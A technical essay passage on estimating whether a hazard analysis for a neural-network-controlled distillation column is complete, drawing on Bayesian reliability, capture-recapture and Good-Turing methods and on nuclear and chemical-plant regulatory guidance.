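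The failure rate can also change without any deliberate change to the system. A failure-free first year is weak evidence about a third year in which the column's condenser has fouled. Hours close together also tend to resemble each other, so Söhnlein and Saglietti, who work on an automatic gearbox controller, look in the operating data for sequences of runs whose behaviour does not depend on earlier events, and extract an independent, representative subset. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic claims.

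Dividing a record in this way requires detailed logs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides whether to intervene in a self-driving car's plans. If the log records failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers, even a deliberately cautious calculation can be too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad suggest labelling each decision with the software version and an "operational slice", such as dry daytime city driving within a certain speed range. For the column, a slice might be "network version 5, light feed, 60 to 80 percent load".

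### Adding prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a controller before it runs, from simulations, proofs or experience with similar plants. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the operating record. The engineer first assigns a probability to each possible failure rate (the prior), then updates these probabilities using the record. But when the record contains few or no failures, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, and engineers can rarely justify a complete prior.

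In conservative Bayesian inference, the engineer states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports, for example "I am 90 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million hours". The engineer then reports the least favourable result across all priors that fit this statement. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes the method.

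Let θ be the prior confidence that the rate is no higher than a design goal ε, and let *p* be the higher rate that the engineer wants to rule out. In the least favourable case, a controller that meets the goal only just meets it, and one that misses the goal has a rate barely above *p*, where a clean record is least likely to expose it. After *T* hours without an event, the confidence that the rate is at most *p* is

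*C* = θe^(−ε*T*) / [θe^(−ε*T*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*pT*)].

For the column, let ε be one event in 1,000,000 hours and *p* one in 100,000. The clean running needed for 95 percent confidence is then:

| Prior confidence in the design goal | Clean running needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9.5 years |
| 50% | 37 years |
| 10% | 65 years |

The simple formula required 34 years, so strong prior evidence saves a lot of time, but weak prior evidence saves none. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. The classical method needs 275 million miles without a fatality to support the claim that a car causes no more fatal accidents than human drivers do. Their method needs 69 million if assessors are already 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if they are only 10 percent confident.

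The saving depends on being able to justify the 90 percent. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it partly on simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by established methods. On the column, that would be the high-pressure trip. The claim would then apply to the column with its trip and would provide little evidence about the network. If the 90 percent came from the hazard analysis, the engineer could not use the result to validate that analysis, because the result would already depend on the analysis being good.

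However long the column runs, the engineer also can't use this method to claim a failure rate below the design goal, because the prior contains no information about lower rates. When failures have occurred, the method can require much more operating experience than the classical one. In an example with 43 fatalities, Zhao and colleagues' method required about 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion for the classical method. The least favourable prior also depends on the question. A prior that gives a conservative answer about whether the rate is below a limit can underestimate the expected number of failures.

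*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes prior beliefs under which additional failure-free runs eventually reduce a cautious engineer's confidence. The likely reason is that a very long failure-free record can also be a sign that the runs were nearly identical.

### Carrying evidence over to a retrained controller

Discarding every hour from before a retraining wastes evidence, but counting them all assumes that the new network is at least as safe as the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculated what lies in between. Suppose version A of a car has driven the 69 million miles it needed, and engineers are confident, but not certain, that version B is no worse:

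| Doubt that B is no worse than A | Fatality-free miles that B still needs |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1% | About 19 million |
| 20% | About 170 million |

If there is a 20 percent doubt that version B is no worse than A, B needs more miles than A did from scratch. The calculation assigns 90 percent confidence directly to A meeting the design goal, whereas confidence in B rests only on the belief that it is no worse than A. An even longer record for A can eventually increase the miles B needs, because as A looks closer to perfect, more of the remaining doubt concerns the case in which A really was almost perfect and B is not.

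A doubt of only 1 percent would be hard to defend for the column's network, because retraining could change how it responds to a loss of cooling. Engineers could reduce the doubt by running the old and retrained versions through the same simulated failures and the plant states saved at past takeovers.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) name retraining as a change that makes past evidence uncertain, but in their example a self-driving car's software stays the same while the season changes from winter to summer. They are 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and they calculate that 1,000 failure-free winter runs can replace about 120 failure-free summer runs.

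The paper's reported confidence levels seem too high. It reports that adding the winter runs to 200 failure-free summer runs raises confidence from 84 to 90 percent. But its assumptions allow a 10 percent chance that the winter failure rate is practically zero while the summer rate is just above the claimed limit. Putting such a case into the paper's formula gives 83 percent without the winter runs and 85 percent with them. The winter runs would then be worth about 160 summer runs, so the paper's exchange rate between the two is still roughly right. The paper leaves software changes for later work.

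### Estimating unfound hazards from two lists

Capture-recapture comes from ecology. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back. If half of a second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the population. In hazard analysis, one team's list of hazards takes the place of the marked fish.

Suppose one team finds 40 hazards on the column, another finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60 percent. If it found 60 percent of all the hazards, its 30 imply a total of 30/0.6 = 50. In general,

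*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of shared hazards. The teams found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different hazards between them, which leaves an estimated 4 unfound.

The estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every hazard was equally easy to find. Suppose the column has another 20 hazards that arise only from the network's reaction to unusual feeds, and no process engineer would think of them. Both lists and their overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 50, but the true total is 70 and the teams have missed 24 hazards.

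The estimate can also be far too low when the teams could in principle find everything. Suppose the column has 25 obvious hazards, which each team finds with a probability of 80 percent, and 100 obscure ones, which each finds with a probability of 10 percent:

| | Number of hazards | Found by each team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 25 | 20 | 16 |
| Obscure | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| All | 125 | 30 | 17 |

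The formula gives 30 × 30/17 = 53 hazards, but there are 125. Most of the overlap comes from the obvious hazards, which makes both teams look more thorough than they are. If the teams instead divide the work, with one concentrating on pipes and the other on training data, they will share few hazards and the estimate will be too high.

### How capture-recapture has performed

*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) applied the formula to real hazard lists for conventional military equipment. It compared the lists of two contractors competing for the same British Ministry of Defence contract. One safety auditor matched the entries halfway through the assessment, and another matched them again at the end.

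| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards found | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |

The final estimate implies that the contractors together had missed about one hazard. Caseley and colleagues call the results very encouraging and suggest that the lists had matured. But the final estimated total is lower than the number of hazards the contractors had listed halfway through, so either some entries were dropped or merged, or the second auditor matched them more generously. In one example, three specific entries from one contractor, including inadequate training, corresponded to "human error" from the other. Broad entries like this can increase the overlap and lower the estimate.

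Both contractors also used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects, so they may well have had the same blind spots. Caseley and colleagues do not compare the estimates with hazards that emerged in service, so we can't tell from their study whether only one hazard was missing. The count also leaves out severity. The contractors disagreed about the severity of 12 of the 35 hazards they both found, and in two cases one contractor rated the hazard negligible while the other rated it catastrophic.

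Software inspection provides a better test of the method because researchers have compared the method's estimates with data from real inspections. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) found that no version of the method was accurate enough with too few inspectors, and that the method could substantially underestimate the number of defects. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* puts the minimum at four inspectors. This result is a reason to distrust an estimate from two lists, although a HAZOP team is not the same as a single inspector. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* recommends a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

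Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, also conclude that widely used formulas often give too low a total. Since the known errors mostly make the estimate too low, a plant owner can reasonably treat it as a minimum unless the teams divided the work. If the estimate is 20 unfound hazards, the owner then has good reason to continue the analysis. An estimate of 4 is a poor reason to stop, because more than 4 may remain.

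For MacGregor's two reviews of the coker, the formula gives an estimate of 160 to 220 causes that both reviews missed. The estimate is rough because the reviews divided causes differently.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

Random tests allow a different estimate, which needs only one team. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while working on German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next test shows a new kind of failure is

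(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of tests).

Suppose testers subject the column to 1,000 random disturbances and sort the failures by cause. Some kinds occur dozens of times and five occur only once. The estimated chance that the next test reveals a new kind is then 5/1,000, or 0.5 percent, so finding one should take about 200 more tests.

This works because a test picked at random from the 1,000 would show a kind not seen in the other 999 only if it showed one of the five kinds that occurred once, and the chance of that is 5 in 1,000. The next test should have about the same chance of showing a new kind, as long as the testers select it in the same way.

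That condition is hard to meet. If cooling failures make up half of the tests but only 1 percent of real disturbances, the 0.5 percent estimate applies only to the test campaign. Testers can correct for this if they know both shares. Each one-off failure from the cooling tests then counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each from the other tests as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If four of the five one-off failures came from the cooling tests, the corrected estimate is (4 × 0.02 + 1.98)/1,000, or about 0.2 percent.

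The estimate also depends on how the testers define a kind of failure. If they classify all five as "sensor fault", which they have seen many times, the estimate drops to zero, although the column is just as dangerous. The 0.5 percent is also a total probability, so it could represent one unseen kind of failure or a hundred very rare ones, and any of them could burst the vessel.

### Tests of the Good-Turing estimate

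*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, a software testing method in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program to find faults. The estimate accurately predicted the chance that the next input would follow a new path through the code. A new path is usually harmless, so it serves as an upper limit on the chance of finding a security weakness.

The closest test on AI systems concerns coding agents, which write and change software. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, used 4,961 recorded sessions and 538 failure categories that they created with the help of a language model. They treated the sessions as the whole population and drew from them at random, so they always knew the true chance of a new kind of failure. That chance fell from about 15 percent to below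 10 percent over 3,000 draws.

Li and colleagues compared upper limits rather than single estimates. The limits based on Good-Turing stayed above the true value in all 1,000 trials, but they were loose. A new method gave tighter limits that stayed above it throughout in 97 percent of the trials, against a target of 95 percent. With the new method, testers can also check the limit after every test and stop when they like the result. They can't do this with an ordinary 95 percent limit, because repeated checking makes them more likely to stop when the limit happens to be too low.

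Even the new method needed about 3,000 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10 percent. Coding agents probably fail in far more ways than a controller with one valve, so the column might need fewer tests, but 10 percent would be a very weak target for a plant.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) describes a variation that may suit learned controllers better. It estimates the total probability of situations for which a machine-learning system has fewer than a chosen number of examples, rather than only those for which it has none. For the column, this could estimate how often the network will encounter combinations of feed, load and temperature that were rare in its training data. Such combinations are not necessarily dangerous, but analysts can look among them for contexts missing from the list.

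Published uses of either estimator on a learned plant controller's hazard list are hard to find, so there is no record of how well they predict later discoveries there. A plant owner could start one with little extra work. After the first 1,000 tests of the column, the testers would write down the prediction of one new kind of failure in the next 200 tests, then run them. One or two new kinds would be consistent with the estimate. If they found six, they had probably changed how they chose the tests or sorted the failures, and they should not use the 0.5 percent estimate to decide when to stop testing.

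## What reviewers and standards ask of a completeness claim

A plant owner who decides that the search for hazards has gone far enough usually has to convince someone else, such as a regulator or an insurer. Nuclear regulators have been unusually open about what would convince them, although they had conventional digital systems in mind. The rules for chemical plants contain little about completeness and more about when the owner must repeat the analysis.

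### A trial of STPA by NRC staff

*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in which 59 NRC staff, including technical reviewers, inspectors, researchers and managers, took part in seminars and workshops on STPA. In the workshops, random groups of two to eight people analysed two real nuclear systems and learned what had gone wrong only after handing in their results. All the groups found real flaws that the original teams had overlooked or considered only superficially. Groups of about four or more were the most consistent.

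The trial favors STPA because every system in it had flaws that conventional analyses had missed. A fair comparison would include systems whose flaws a conventional analysis had caught, to see whether STPA misses any of those. The study also does not report how many flaws each group missed or how many false ones it listed. An STPA expert was available to answer questions, and Thomas, the lead author, helped develop the method.

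In another exercise, the staff received finished STPA results that contained mistakes. They found and corrected common ones and wrote questions that an applicant would have to answer. This is closer to a reviewer's daily work, but an error in a written analysis is easier to notice than a hazard the analysis has left out.

### What the staff would still need

The NRC participants wrote their own list of what they lacked. They were considering a safety system without design diversity, whose safety case rests largely on the claim that STPA, or a similar method, has identified all significant hazards. Design diversity means adding a second system built differently, so that one design flaw is unlikely to disable both. For a system without it, the staff wanted assurance comparable to what NRC's existing criteria provide, plus a margin for their own inexperience with the method.

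**Analyst competence.** The staff thought the quality of an analysis depends on who does it, but NRC had no criteria for judging the people who perform STPA or check its results. It also had none for suppliers who analyse their own components. The staff suggested NRC's licensing of reactor operators as a possible model. The team analysing the column would need to understand distillation, STPA and neural-network training. Few people know all three, so a reviewer should ask which member supplied each kind of knowledge.

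**Quality of input information.** Vague requirements are hard to turn into tests, and engineers can introduce new hazards as they turn requirements into a detailed design and then into code. A learned controller's training data, reward and simulator can introduce hazards too. A reviewer told only that the column's network trained on two years of plant data would still need to know whether those years included a cooling failure.

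NRC also lacked sufficiently specific criteria for judging the results of a hazard analysis. Rebstock (2022), in *Hazard Analysis*, looked for review criteria on behalf of NRC's research office and found very few, although there was plenty of guidance on performing an analysis. Part of the difficulty is unavoidable because modern hazard analysis, as Rebstock describes it, is a formal way of generating questions, with no guarantee that the questions are complete. Even so, Rebstock writes that it "may well be the only available avenue" to adequate assurance for digital systems of more than trivial complexity.

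The staff needed to know how to judge whether test cases derived from the analysis are effective. They also wanted evidence that the finished system satisfies the constraints in the analysis, and believed that current verification practice would not be adequate for a system without diversity. Like fault injection, these tests are not evidence that the analysis is complete.

NRC has nevertheless accepted an STPA-based hazard analysis in at least one application. NuScale, which designs small reactors, used STPA to analyse four safety systems. NEI's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure in High Safety-Significant Safety-Related Digital I&C* (2021) quotes a passage from NRC's evaluation in which the staff concluded that the analysis had identified "the hazards of concern". This is a weaker finding than a conclusion that the analysis missed no significant hazard.

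### What RIL-1101 looks for

The main review document Rebstock found was NRC's *Technical Basis to Review Hazard Analysis of Digital Safety Systems*, a 2015 research letter usually called RIL-1101. It concentrates on what it calls contributory hazards, which are weaknesses in an organisation, process or method that can lead to a flaw in a safety system. For these weaknesses, it describes conditions that would reduce the number of possible hazards and that NRC could turn into acceptance criteria.

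RIL-1101 covers a system's development from concept through requirements and architecture to software. Its appendices cover analysts' competence, the quality of their information, unrecognised dependencies and the monitoring of assumptions while a system runs. A reviewer could apply much of this to a learned controller. For the column, training the controller without any cooling failures would be a contributory hazard, and the matching condition would require the training runs to include every listed context. The sensor line shared by the controller and the trip would be an unrecognised dependency.

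A reviewer using this approach judges how the developers worked, and can do so without knowing what they missed. The evidence is indirect, however, because a careful organisation can still miss a hazard.

Rebstock judged RIL-1101 an adequate initial basis for future guidance, to be considered alongside experience gained since 2015. The report's summary urges NRC to move on to a new document on hazard analysis, but its closing section states that the research office saw no need for a new technical-basis document. RIL-1101, which appears not to have been replaced, was written to help NRC create review guidance, so an applicant cannot treat it as a set of requirements.

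### How NEI 20-07 scores controls

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US nuclear industry's trade association, has proposed a more numerical approach called NEI 20-07. It deals with common-cause failure, in which one hidden flaw disables several redundant parts of a safety system at once. The 2021 draft applies to conventional digital protection systems and has four main steps:

1. Assume that the whole system fails, and calculate how much this raises the yearly frequency of core damage and of a large early release of radioactive material.
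2. Convert the increase into a risk reduction objective. An increase in core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ a year gives objective A, the strictest. The objective drops one grade for each factor of ten, down to D. Above 10⁻³, the owner has to change the design.
3. Use STPA to list unsafe control actions and loss scenarios.
4. Choose controls for each loss scenario and score them against a threshold that depends on the objective.

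The score of a control is

*E* = log₂(*a*₁ × *a*₂ × ... × *k*),

where each *a* is a number assigned to an attribute, such as the type of control or its strength, and *k* is a scaling constant. NEI leaves the actual numbers to other procedures. Suppose that in the column an engineering change has a type value of 8 and a procedure has a value of 2, that high strength counts as 4 and low strength as 2, and that *k* is 1. A separate pressure sensor for the trip then scores log₂(8 × 4) = 5. A weekly check of the shared sensor line, with low strength, scores log₂(2 × 2) = 2.

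To combine controls, the analyst ranks them from highest to lowest score and gives each one two-thirds the weight of the one before. If the analyst then adds the weighted scores, the sensor and the weekly check together score 5 + ⅔ × 2 = 6.3. Three procedures that score 2 each would reach 2 + 1.3 + 0.9 = 4.2, and no number of them could exceed 6, so an owner cannot meet a strict objective by adding more weak procedures.

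The scores still depend on judgement, although the formula makes the judgements consistent. NEI says the method is based on information entropy and reduces human bias, but in the same draft it calls the baseline values arbitrary and states that a score is not a probability. Choosing different type values could move a control from below the threshold to above it.

A more serious problem for completeness is that the system meets its objective when the controls for the listed scenarios score highly enough, so omitting a scenario makes the objective easier to reach. The draft's reactor example includes a scenario much like the column's frozen pressure reading, in which an operator bypasses a measurement and the controller keeps using the last good value. The scoring can help the owner choose between redundant channels and a limit on bypasses, but only if an analyst has listed that scenario.

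### HAZCADS and the status of the proposals

A later draft, NEI's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure in High Safety-Significant Safety-Related Digital I&C* (2023), turns the method into a safety case, a structured argument with claims and supporting evidence. The applicant has to show that "credible and likely" sources of common-cause failure have been identified and dealt with. This claim is easier to defend than one about all significant hazards, but the word "credible" can exclude the unusual combinations of conditions that might disrupt a neural network.

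The case relies on two EPRI methods: HAZCADS to identify the unsafe control actions, and DRAM to find their causes and choose controls. HAZCADS combines STPA with fault trees, diagrams that trace a system failure back to combinations of smaller events. In *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis*, Williams and Clark (2019) explain that analysts add the unsafe control actions to the fault tree as events, then calculate every minimal combination of events that would make the system fail.

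For a made-up nuclear feedwater system, the ordinary fault tree gave 36 combinations and the extended one gave 256:

| What the combination contains | Number |
|---|---|
| Only failures of non-digital equipment | 36 |
| Such failures together with unsafe control actions | 120 |
| Only unsafe control actions | 100 |

The conventional tree had none of the last 220. Williams and Clark simulated none of them, so the count shows how much the conventional tree left out but not how many of the additions could happen. As with the context tables described earlier, the search is exhaustive only over the events in the tree. The analysis also found that 8 of the 18 digital components did not contribute to the loss of feedwater. A reviewer should treat that result with the same caution, because a missing control action could make a component look harmless.

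EPRI published Revision 2 of HAZCADS and Revision 1 of DRAM in November 2025 (Gibson, 2026, *2026 EPRI Update*), and both are now free to the public.

The status of NEI 20-07 is less settled. NEI (2023) submitted it for review in July 2023, and by March 2024 had asked to return and replace the draft. NRC and NEI were still discussing staff questions in April 2024. In July 2025, NEI demonstrated the method in a two-day exercise that NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2025) describes as a "pre-submittal meeting". NRC's *Summary of July 23 and 24, 2025, Public Meeting* (2025) identifies the version as Draft Revision E2. There is no sign of an NRC endorsement since then, so an owner should treat NEI 20-07 as a proposal.

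### Revalidation and change in chemical plants

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety management rule covers plants that hold large enough quantities of certain dangerous chemicals. The owner must carry out a process hazard analysis, for which HAZOP is one of the accepted methods. The team must include people who know the process and the method, and must consider earlier incidents that could have been catastrophic. The rule sets no test for completeness. Instead, it requires a team to update and revalidate the analysis at least every five years, and it requires the owner to begin investigating a serious incident or near miss within 48 hours.

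In the European Union, the Seveso III Directive similarly requires operators of the highest-risk sites to review their safety reports at least every five years. They must also review them after a major accident, or when new facts or technical knowledge justify it. Such knowledge could include a discovery about how a type of neural network fails.

Two international standards add to these duties. *IEC 61882*, on HAZOP, acknowledges that no study is guaranteed to find every hazard and advises against relying on HAZOP alone for a complex system. *IEC 61511*, which covers safety trips in the process industries, requires its users to analyze the effects of a modification before making it, and to compare how often the trips are needed in practice with the frequency assumed in the risk assessment. If the column's analysts assumed one high-pressure trip in ten years and the plant has two in its first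 year, the analysis is probably missing something.

A five-year revalidation interval suits equipment that changes slowly. A controller that engineers retrain every month would go through 60 versions in that time, so it matters whether retraining counts as a change.

The US rule requires owners to review changes to a process's technology, equipment and procedures before making them, but it exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. It does not mention retraining. The safer reading is that retraining is a change, because it replaces the control rule that moves the valve, and an engineer who rewrote that rule by hand would be making a change. An owner could argue that a new network with the same inputs, outputs and purity target is a replacement in kind. That argument is weak if the specification does not cover what the network does when cooling fails,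 because the old and new versions could then both satisfy it and still respond in opposite ways.

A test for nuclear plants applies more directly to completeness. Under US regulation 50.59, an owner may make some changes without NRC's prior approval, but not one that could create a type of accident that the plant's safety analysis has not evaluated. NRC guidance on the regulation refers to a 2020 supplement for digital modifications. In June 2026, NRC (2026) endorsed, with clarifications, an industry method for evaluating changes at plants licensed under a newer, risk-informed approach. For a retrained network, the owner would have to show that the new version creates no new type of accident, which again depends on how well the analysts searched.

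Reviewing every version would be impractical for a controller that retrains daily, like the one that Luo and colleagues tested in commercial buildings. The US Food and Drug Administration's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled medical devices lets a manufacturer seek advance approval for a plan that describes the permitted modifications, their possible effects and how the manufacturer will test them. A column owner could similarly have the retraining procedure reviewed once, then install each new version only if it passes tests on a fixed set of simulated failures. A change to the reward, the sensors or the permitted load would fall outside the plan and need its own review.

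### Guidance on AI

Recent guidance on AI contains little about checking whether a hazard analysis is complete. In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise developers to build on established safety engineering and to consider the consequences of a failure and how much autonomy the AI has. This advice is general and includes no criterion for accepting a list of hazards.

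*ISO/IEC TR 5469*, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, is more useful for deciding how much a hazard analysis has to prove. It classifies an AI system partly by whether it carries out the safety function itself, affects it indirectly, or is separated well enough to have no effect on it. The column's learned controller has an indirect effect even though the trip is a different device, because raising steam at the wrong times can make the trip act more often.

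The report also recognises that existing safety standards cannot fully cover some AI technology. Developers of such technology have to identify the desired properties and find suitable ways to show that the technology has them. The report itself sets no requirements. The 2010 edition of *IEC 61508* recommends against using AI for fault correction in all but the lowest class of safety software. An owner would therefore find it much easier to justify a learned controller alongside a conventional trip than a learned trip.

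### A safety argument for the column

These sources suggest that the owner should make a limited claim and say in advance what would overturn it. For the column, the claim could be:

*The hazard list is complete enough to run network version 5 on light feed at 60 to 80 percent load, with independent trips for high pressure and low liquid level in service.*

"Complete enough" here means that the trips would stop any missing hazard before serious harm, or that it would be too rare to exceed the owner's accident target. The claim has five branches:

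| Branch | Evidence | Strongest doubt | Observation that reopens the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list covers every serious kind of harm | Lists by two separate teams, accidents on similar columns | Both teams have the same training and blind spots | A similar column suffers a kind of harm not on the list |
| The list covers the contexts that upset this network | Context table, search for high pressure and low level, random disturbances | The tests never varied the condition that matters | A dangerous run or an operator override matches no entry |
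| The simulator is right about the dangerous states | Heat balance, test with reduced cooling during a shutdown | A partial loss of cooling may not resemble a total loss | Pressure rises faster than the predicted range allows |
| The trips do not depend on the controller | Separate sensor lines and shut-off valves, regular tests | A shared power supply or the same maintenance error | One fault affects a trip and the controller together |
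| The column stays within the stated conditions | Continuous checks of feed, load and network version | Something unmonitored changes, such as the condenser's condition | Feed or load leaves its range, or engineers install a new network |

The second branch is the weakest, because process engineers have little experience of what causes a network to make errors, and the Good-Turing estimate applies only to disturbances chosen in the same way as the tests. A reviewer with one day for this case should probably spend it on this branch, proposing conditions the testers left out and asking to see the runs.

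The owner has to put numbers on the reopening conditions in advance, as with the limits in a simulator test. Suppose the simulator predicts that the pressure will rise by 0.02 to 0.03 bar a minute when cooling is reduced by a fifth. If the pressure rises by 0.05 bar a minute in the shutdown test, the third branch fails.

The conditions must also be strict enough to matter but not so strict that people ignore them. In the earlier example of 40 operator takeovers, three involved behaviour that matched no entry, and each of these would reopen the analysis under this argument. The owner might hand the column back to the conventional controller until analysts had recreated the event in the simulator, which could take a day or two. That is tolerable for three events a year, but thirty would mean the completeness claim had been premature.

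### Whether independent trips make completeness less important

There is a good case for worrying less about the controller's hazard list when the trips are independent. A high-pressure trip responds to pressure whatever caused it, so it can stop an overpressure that no analyst foresaw. The owner then has to identify a few physical limits instead of a million contexts. Engineers can test a trip and inspect its logic in a way they cannot inspect a neural network. NRC staff reasoned similarly, since they were most concerned about completeness in systems without diversity.

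*IEC 61511* also does not allow the owner to assume in a risk assessment that an ordinary control system causes dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). At that rate, if the trip fails on one demand in 100, the column's vessel would reach its limit about once in 1,100 years, ignoring the relief valve. Analysts can make this calculation without having named every unsafe action.

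It does require the real rate of dangerous failures to be no worse than the assumed one. Suppose an unlisted feed arrives every two years, and each time the network drives the pressure to the trip setting. The vessel would then reach its limit about once in 200 years, more than five times as often as before, although the trip is just as reliable. Operating experience may not establish the real rate quickly. *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (Liu and Ma, 2026) describes robust reliability estimates as a challenge even for conventional nuclear controllers.

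An unlisted hazard can also defeat a trip that works as designed. In the simulated loss of cooling with steam raised, the pressure took almost five minutes to climb the 1.2 bar from the trip setting to the vessel's limit. If an unforeseen sequence of commands let water collect in the column and then boiled it suddenly, raising the pressure by 5 bar a minute, the same climb would take 14 seconds. A shut-off valve that takes 20 seconds to close would be too slow, and closing it would not stop the water already boiling. Trips also don't protect against harms they don't measure, such as a contaminated product that reacts dangerously in the next unit.

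The nuclear industry is debating how far analysis can replace independent equipment. NRC's policy from 1993 required a diverse means of performing any safety function that a common-cause failure could disable. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, asked the Commission to allow risk-informed cases, including some with no diverse automatic system. According to NEI's 2023 draft, the Commission then expanded the policy. NEI argues that diverse systems add complexity and cost, and still leave some sources of common-cause failure unaddressed. But an owner who relies on a hazard analysis to justify removing the diverse system needs a more complete analysis than before.

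The column's independent trips are a good reason to accept a list that may lack some of the network's odd contexts, but not one that may lack a kind of physical harm, a fast route to a known harm or a shared part. The owner needs to know all three to choose and design the trips.
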